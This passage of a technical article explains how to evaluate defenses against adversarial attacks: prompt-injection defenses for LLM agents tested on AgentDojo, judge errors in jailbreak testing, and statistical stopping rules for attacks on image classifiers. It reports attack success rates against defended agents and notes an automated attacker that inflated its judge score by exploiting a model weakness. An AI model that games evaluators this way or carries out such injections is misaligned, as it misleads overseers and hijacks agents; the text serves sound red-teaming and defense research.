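| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
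| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed prompts never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, while the search succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios. As with FAB on the k-winners-take-all network, a zero success rate for one kind of attack was no evidence of how another kind would perform. These models date from 2025, so the rates don't describe current models.

Nasr and colleagues also compared the search with the human contestants on 29 scenarios. For each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans because it sets the best results of many people against a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would help the search considerably,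 because its results vary a lot from run to run.

### How a judge's errors add up

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt, and the judge wrongly labels 1% of its answers harmful. If the tester tries 100 times and counts the prompt as broken after one success, the probability of a false success is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is about 10% after ten tries and over 99.9% after 800. To keep that chance below 5% over 800 tries, the judge could be wrong at most about once in 15,600 answers. In a cascade, these errors look like marginal drops in robust accuracy, because each new attack gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

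The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every prompt. If the judge makes most of its errors on a few kinds of answer, some prompts produce repeated false successes while others produce none, and fewer than 63% of prompts are affected. But an attack guided by the judge's score can produce many more false successes, since it may search for the judge's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues saw this in one of their reinforcement-learning runs, where the attacker raised its score by exploiting a known weakness of language models, which revealed nothing about the defense. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

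Checking only the apparent successes takes much less work than checking every answer. If a second judge also has a 1% error rate, and the two judges' errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong about the same answer is 1 in 10,000. Over 100 tries, the probability of a false success falls from 63% to about 1%. Two judges built on similar models will probably share some errors, so a person should still read at least a sample.

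When an attack's goal is an action, the test can check whether the action happened, without a judge reading the answer. AgentDojo does this automatically, but its check sometimes failed in the contest, and human judges had to settle the appeals. Appeals mostly correct cases where a successful attack was wrongly rejected, because contestants have little reason to report an attack that was wrongly accepted.

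### Why the number of tries must be stated

If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt with probability p on each try, the probability of at least one harmful answer in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 63%. A safe model would have the same measured success rate if the judge wrongly flagged 1% of its answers, so someone has to read the answers to tell the two cases apart.

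The formula also shows why there is no natural point at which to stop sampling. Repeating an attempt on a deterministic classifier adds nothing, because the same image always gets the same answer. With a sampled model, each repetition is a new chance, so the success rate approaches 100% on every prompt where p is above zero as the number of tries grows. A prompt with p = 0.1% will probably survive 100 tries, but it has about an even chance of failing within 700. In the human contest, between 0% and 2.4% of the submissions against MELON succeeded, depending on the model.

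As the number of votes grows, a majority vote on a given input settles on the most common answer, so a tester can add draws until the measured accuracy stops changing. If every input can fail, accuracy based on the worst of n draws instead falls toward zero as n grows, so that figure means little unless n is reported.

A report on a random system should therefore state how many different attempts the attacker made, how many times each was sampled, and whether one success was enough. The right number of tries depends on the attacker. Ten may suit a service that blocks accounts quickly, while a model that people can download allows as many as the attacker can pay for. Nasr and colleagues plot the success rate against the number of queries, so readers can find the rate at whatever limit applies.

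## What evidence justifies stopping?

A tester can always run one more attack, so every evaluation ends with a decision to stop. Testers usually justify stopping by showing that the latest attack broke no additional inputs, or that longer and repeated runs did not change the result. They can also check whether the attacks were working properly and, for a few networks, prove that no attack could do much better.

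### The latest attack broke nothing

On RaWideResNet, Square Attack broke none of 7,107 survivors. A shortcut called the rule of three turns this zero into an upper limit on the attack's break rate. Suppose the attack would break a share q of all images like these survivors. The probability that it breaks none of n randomly chosen ones is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nq)

The probability that the attack breaks none of the n survivors falls to 5% when nq is about 3, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. With 95% confidence, q is therefore at most 3/n. For 7,107 survivors, this limit is 0.042%, or one image in about 2,400. At 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n, or 0.065%. If the attack breaks one image instead of none, as FAB-T did on the same network, the 95% limit is about 4.7/n.

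When an attack breaks no images, the upper limit on its break rate applies only to that attack, with those settings, on similar images. On M4, the network with k-winners-take-all activations, FAB-T broke none of the images, which limits its break rate to 1.2%, but Square Attack then broke 45% of the same images. The formula for the limit works because the test images are roughly a random sample of similar images. No comparable formula covers the next kind of attack, even after several attacks in a row break nothing, because the attacks tried are not a random sample of all possible attacks. A high optimality index doesn't rule out a stronger new attack either, since it compares an attack only with others in the pool.

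Square Attack chooses its squares at random, so a second run might break one of the 7,107 images even though the first broke none.

### Longer runs change nothing

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations and checking whether the attack breaks more inputs. They expect gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 to converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations, but mention a case that needed a million. Black-box attacks often take far longer, and more than 100,000 queries is not unusual. AutoAttack's Square Attack stops at 5,000 queries, so if it breaks no further inputs on a hard model, the query limit may be the only reason.

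If doubling the number of iterations doesn't make the attack more successful, the attack probably didn't stop too early. It may still be following a useless gradient or targeting the wrong class, and more steps don't help with either problem. Carlini and colleagues also recommend restarts, and report that at least ten random starting points have worked well.

### Estimating what the next restart would break

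A tester who has run many restarts of an attack can use the Good-Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, to estimate how many new inputs the next restart would break. The only result it needs from the earlier restarts is the number of inputs broken in exactly one of them.

Let pᵢ be the probability that one full restart breaks input i. The next restart breaks input i for the first time if all n earlier restarts failed and this one succeeds, which has probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of new inputs is

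new = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Now let K₁ be the number of inputs that exactly one of the n restarts broke. For each input, any of the n restarts could be the successful one, so

expected K₁ = n · Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by n gives almost the same sum, with one fewer factor of (1 − pᵢ). K₁/n is therefore a slight overestimate on average, which is safer when deciding whether to stop. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting, gives the exact version, which counts the inputs broken once in n + 1 restarts and divides by n + 1.

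If 6 inputs have each broken in exactly one of 20 restarts (K₁ = 6), the next restart should break about 6/20 = 0.3 new inputs, or 0.003 percentage points of robust accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images. The expected gain never rises from one restart to the next, so ten more restarts should break about three new inputs at most. The estimate is rough because a count of 6 has a standard error of about 2.4. If K₁ is zero, the rule of three applies again. The expected K₁ is then below 3 with 95% confidence, and the next restart should break fewer than 3/20 = 0.15 new inputs.

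To compute K₁, the tester must keep attacking inputs that have broken once, which a cascade doesn't do. The tester can drop an input once it has broken twice, because it can no longer count toward K₁. On RaWideResNet, 20 runs of APGD-CE would take up to 10 hours and 20 runs of Square Attack about 11 days. A single run is no use for this, because every input it breaks has broken exactly once.

The derivation assumes that the restarts are independent and that each has the same chance of breaking a given input. It doesn't assume that inputs are equally hard or that they are independent of one another. Random starting points satisfy the assumption, but several common procedures don't:

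- An attack with no randomness does the same thing each time. K₁ is zero from the second run on, and the estimate means nothing.
- APGD-T's nine runs each aim at a different class, so they count together as one restart.
- A³ uses its first restart to choose the directions of later ones, and it stops attacking the images that look hardest.

The estimate also covers only the next few restarts. Suppose 100 inputs each have a 0.01% chance of breaking per restart. After 20 restarts, there is an 82% chance that none has broken, so K₁ is zero. An attacker who ran 10,000 restarts would break about 63 of the inputs.

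A related formula, Chao's lower bound, estimates the minimum number of additional inputs the attack could break with unlimited restarts. If K₁ inputs were broken exactly once and K₂ exactly twice, that minimum is about K₁²/(2K₂). With K₁ = 6 and K₂ = 3, it is 6 inputs. A large estimate can justify continuing, but a small one can't justify stopping because the true number may be higher.

### From fuzzing to attacks

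*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these estimates, which ecologists had already used to judge how many species a survey had missed, to fuzzing, which tests software for faults by running it on large numbers of generated inputs. Each input corresponds to one animal caught, and the behavior it triggers, such as the path it takes through the program, corresponds to the animal's species. If many behaviors have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all.

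The Good-Turing estimate also applies when a test has found no faults. Any fault would be a new species, so its probability is included in the total probability of unseen species. As *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, the estimate is therefore an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes an error.

Böhme tested the approach on six open-source programs, fuzzing them for a total of 8.2 months. The fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on earlier results, which violates the assumption of independence. The estimates still had reasonably low bias, which shrank as the fuzzer ran longer. This is mildly encouraging for attacks whose restarts learn from one another, although nobody has shown that the result carries over.

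For attacks, a restart corresponds to a generated input and a test image corresponds to a species. One restart can break hundreds of images, so the result is an expected number of images rather than a probability. Böhme also describes a model for this case, in which one input can belong to several species.

No published robustness evaluation appears to use the Good-Turing estimate this way, although doing so needs no new theory. The closest work addresses related problems. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses the estimate to measure how much of what a deployed machine-learning system will encounter lies outside its well-tested range. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) studies repeated attempts to jailbreak a language model, but assumes that the success probabilities of different prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family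 of curves between 0 and 1. That assumption allows predictions for far more attempts than anyone has run, but they can be badly wrong if the curve doesn't fit the rarest successes. Good-Turing requires no assumption about the curve's shape, but it can't predict as far ahead.

With language models, a judge's mistakes would distort the estimate. If a judge wrongly reports success once in 10,000 attempts, then 20 attempts on each of 1,000 safe prompts produce about two false successes. These would nearly always fall on different prompts, so both would count toward K₁.

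### AutoAttack raised no warning

Since September 2021, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, AutoAttack has automatically checked for models that its standard version may not suit. It warns the tester in five cases:

- Square Attack lowers robust accuracy further than the white-box attacks did.
- The gradient is zero.
- The model gives different outputs for the same input.
- The model runs an optimization while classifying an image.
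- The model returns probabilities instead of logits.

Zero gradients and a successful Square Attack are both signs of gradient masking. Models with random outputs call for AutoAttack's version for random models. A model that optimizes at test time can change its behavior in response to the attack. Returning probabilities instead of logits is a simple mistake with large effects, because the conversion loses information to rounding that even the DLR loss can't recover.

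RobustBench excludes models from its leaderboard if they have zero gradients, are randomized, or optimize at test time. Croce and colleagues argue that with these restrictions, testers can mostly estimate robustness accurately without an adaptive attack. A tester can therefore use AutoAttack's warnings to check whether a model is of the kind the attack was designed for.

The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, because Square Attack reveals a problem only if it outperforms the gradient attacks. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation, so comparing the two kinds of attack isn't guaranteed to expose every flawed evaluation. For example, RobustBench doesn't flag the MeanSparse networks, although AutoAttack overstated their robustness.

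### Accuracy reaches zero without a limit

With a large enough epsilon, every model must fail. At an L-infinity epsilon of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid gray. The model has to give that gray image a single label, so on a test set with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. With no limit on epsilon, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, and accuracy should be zero. If it isn't, Carlini and colleagues conclude that the tester is applying the attack incorrectly.

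Plotting accuracy against epsilon until accuracy reaches zero also reveals other errors. Every change allowed at a small epsilon is also allowed at a larger one, so the attack's success rate should never fall as epsilon grows. Some robustness claims are impossible regardless of the attack results. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no classifier can be robust at larger distances than that on typical digits.

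Testing random noise is another check that takes little compute. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random changes on each image, and a few hundred thousand on a smaller group of about a hundred images. If noise fools the model on an image where an attack failed, the attack needs improvement.

Driving accuracy to zero at a large epsilon is weak evidence that an attack works at a small one, because larger changes can move the search past flat or jagged regions. A tester should also require the attack to succeed on every image. Pintor and colleagues ran attacks with no limit on epsilon against several defenses whose original evaluations were wrong, using ten images for each. The original attack on a defense that trains several diverse networks failed on only three of the ten, and the one on k-winners-take-all failed on four, although both attacks had greatly overstated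 robustness at the usual epsilon.

### No sign that the attack failed

Pintor and colleagues turned this check into one of six indicators, each of which detects a known way for a gradient attack to fail.

| Indicator | When it fires | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | Use a substitute gradient (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random changes |
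| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later image that the model gets right | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | At least 1% of the total progress in the loss came in the last ten iterations | More iterations or a larger step |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the real one | A better substitute or loss |
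| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on the change | A different loss |

Pintor and colleagues found silent success, a programming error, in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries.

The indicators were tested on defenses whose original evaluations had known errors. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images for five of these defenses. The last column shows the result after applying the remedies chosen using the indicators.

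| Defense | Original attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR, untargeted | After remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| One of Yu and colleagues' detectors | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

At least two indicators flagged every original attack. Each APGD version nearly broke some defenses but left another mostly intact. With deep neural rejection, which adds a class for suspicious inputs, the model often gives all classes nearly equal scores. This makes the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small, and the attack works poorly.

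An indicator that still fires is a good reason to continue the evaluation. On k-winners-take-all, two of the six indicators still fired after the remedies had cut accuracy to 9%, so Pintor and colleagues concluded that a longer or smoother attack could do better on some images.

When no indicator fires, the conclusion is much weaker. Pintor and colleagues compare their method with software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that none are left. PGD with the cross-entropy loss left their adversarially trained network at 48% robust accuracy, and none of the indicators fired. On a network from the same software library, Croce and Hein found that APGD-CE left 51.72% and APGD-T left 49.32%. A smooth, fully converged search can still miss adversarial examples in a class it did not target.

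### The attack finds planted examples

Another way to test an attack is to give it a model that certainly has adversarial examples and see whether it finds them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this separately for each test image:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Create many random variations of the image well inside the epsilon limit and label them 0, along with the original. Create one or more exactly at the limit and label them 1.
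3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups. If it can't do so perfectly, skip this image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its outputs cover the same range as the original logits.
5. Run the original attack on the new two-class model.

Every variation labeled 1 is an adversarial example, because it lies within epsilon and the model classifies it differently from the original image. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds any adversarial example, and an attack passes at 0.95. Most of the network is unchanged, so anything that hides its gradients should still be present.

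Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defenses whose original evaluations had all been too weak, and it detected the weakness in 11 of them. Two of the defenses had never been broken before, and the researchers used the test to find the errors in both evaluations. The original attack on a defense by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04 on the test. The attack code allowed the network's normalization statistics to change during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 increased the score to 1.0 and reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

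The other defense, by Yang and colleagues, rejects inputs that look adversarial, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Such defenses have a second, inverted test, in which the attack must find a planted example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one of the two tests by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack on this defense scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. A new attack scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

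Two flawed evaluations passed, which shows what this kind of test can miss. One used a working attack but moved each image away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class, so when the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test didn't reveal this error because the new two-class model always classifies the original image correctly. For the other evaluation, the planted examples were too easy to find. Random guessing with about as many samples as the attack had queries succeeded on more than 75% of the images.

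The tester must choose the test's difficulty carefully. Planting more examples makes the test easier, and drawing the decision boundary closer to the planted examples makes it harder. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version, easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, and then comparing the attack with random guessing. If the two perform similarly, passing the test means little. Because the tester sets the difficulty, nobody can convert a score into a number of missed adversarial examples. An attack that finds 96% of the planted examples may not find 96% of the natural ones.

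The new model also has only one wrong class, so an untargeted attack can't pick a bad target, and the test can't reveal the weakness that APGD-T corrects on ordinary networks. Zimmermann and colleagues present passing the test as necessary for a trustworthy evaluation. Failing is more informative, and it can be useful even after an attack has broken a defense. In four cases, the improved attack that had broken a defense still failed the test, which suggests that a stronger attack exists.

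### A certified lower bound

Only a proof can limit what every possible attack might find, including attacks not yet invented. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified lower bound and the accuracy measured by a cascade, as on the MNIST network with a proved bound. The gap is even narrower for one CIFAR-10 network.

| | CIFAR-10, epsilon 8/255 | MNIST, epsilon 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 44.73% | 98.38% |
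| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 32.64% | 93.96% |
| Proved lower bound | 32.24% | 93.32% |
| Images neither broken nor proved safe | 40 | 64 |

Further attacks could lower the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by at most 0.40 points, because 40 images remain undecided. Those are the only images worth attacking again. A million queries on each would take 40 million in all, not much more than the standard cascade uses on the 3,264 images that survive it.

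As Carlini and colleagues note, the proof covers only the images in the test set. As an estimate for similar images, 32.24% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.47 points, which is larger than the whole bracket. The proof is also limited to one threat model and depends on the verification program being correct.

On CIFAR-10, the main drawback of certification is lower clean accuracy. The certified network, which has only five layers, misclassifies more than half of the ordinary test images. RaWideResNet has no comparable proof, but even if a future attack halved its 71.07% robust accuracy, it would still be ahead of the certified network. On MNIST, which is much easier, the certified network loses little clean accuracy.

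Larger networks rarely have a useful lower bound. In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the L-infinity limit had 99 entries, and the 32.24% was the only proved figure listed for any of them. The network with that figure ranked 92nd. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues still judged certified defenses to be less robust than adversarially trained networks.

Some certificates do scale to large networks, but for a different kind of model. Carlini and colleagues mentioned in 2019 that the best methods could certify a small amount of robustness on ImageNet. One approach, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the network's answers. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no change smaller than

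r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in L2 distance can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, r is 0.58, which is more than the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5.

This certificate applies to the vote, not the original network, and it holds only with a stated confidence because the tester estimates p from a finite number of copies. It is also weak when converted to L-infinity distance. An L2 radius of 0.58 guarantees safety against L-infinity changes of about 2.7/255 on CIFAR-10, where testers use a limit of 8/255, and about 0.4/255 on ImageNet images of the usual size, where they use 4/255. For a large network under the standard L-infinity limit, a tester therefore usually has to rely on evidence from attacks.

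### What each ground rules out

| Ground for stopping | Error it excludes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The latest attack broke none of n survivors | That attack would break more than about 3/n of similar inputs (95% confidence) | Any other kind of attack might succeed |
| Doubling the iterations changes nothing | The attack stopped too early | The search follows a useless gradient or the wrong class |
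| Few inputs broke exactly once in n restarts | The next restart would break many more | Rare successes over thousands of restarts, and other attacks |
| AutoAttack raises no warning | Randomness, zero gradients, test-time optimization, softmax outputs, and masking severe enough for Square Attack to win | Milder masking, as with MeanSparse |
| Accuracy reaches zero with no limit | The attack is badly broken | The attack fails only at small epsilon |
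| No failure indicator fires | Six known failures of gradient attacks | Unknown failures, and adversarial examples in classes the attack never aimed at |
| The attack finds planted examples | The attack is too weak for examples of the chosen difficulty | Harder natural examples, poor target classes, and mistakes in how the tester uses the attack |
| A certified lower bound is close to the attacked figure | Any attack could lower the figure much further | Other images and other threat models |
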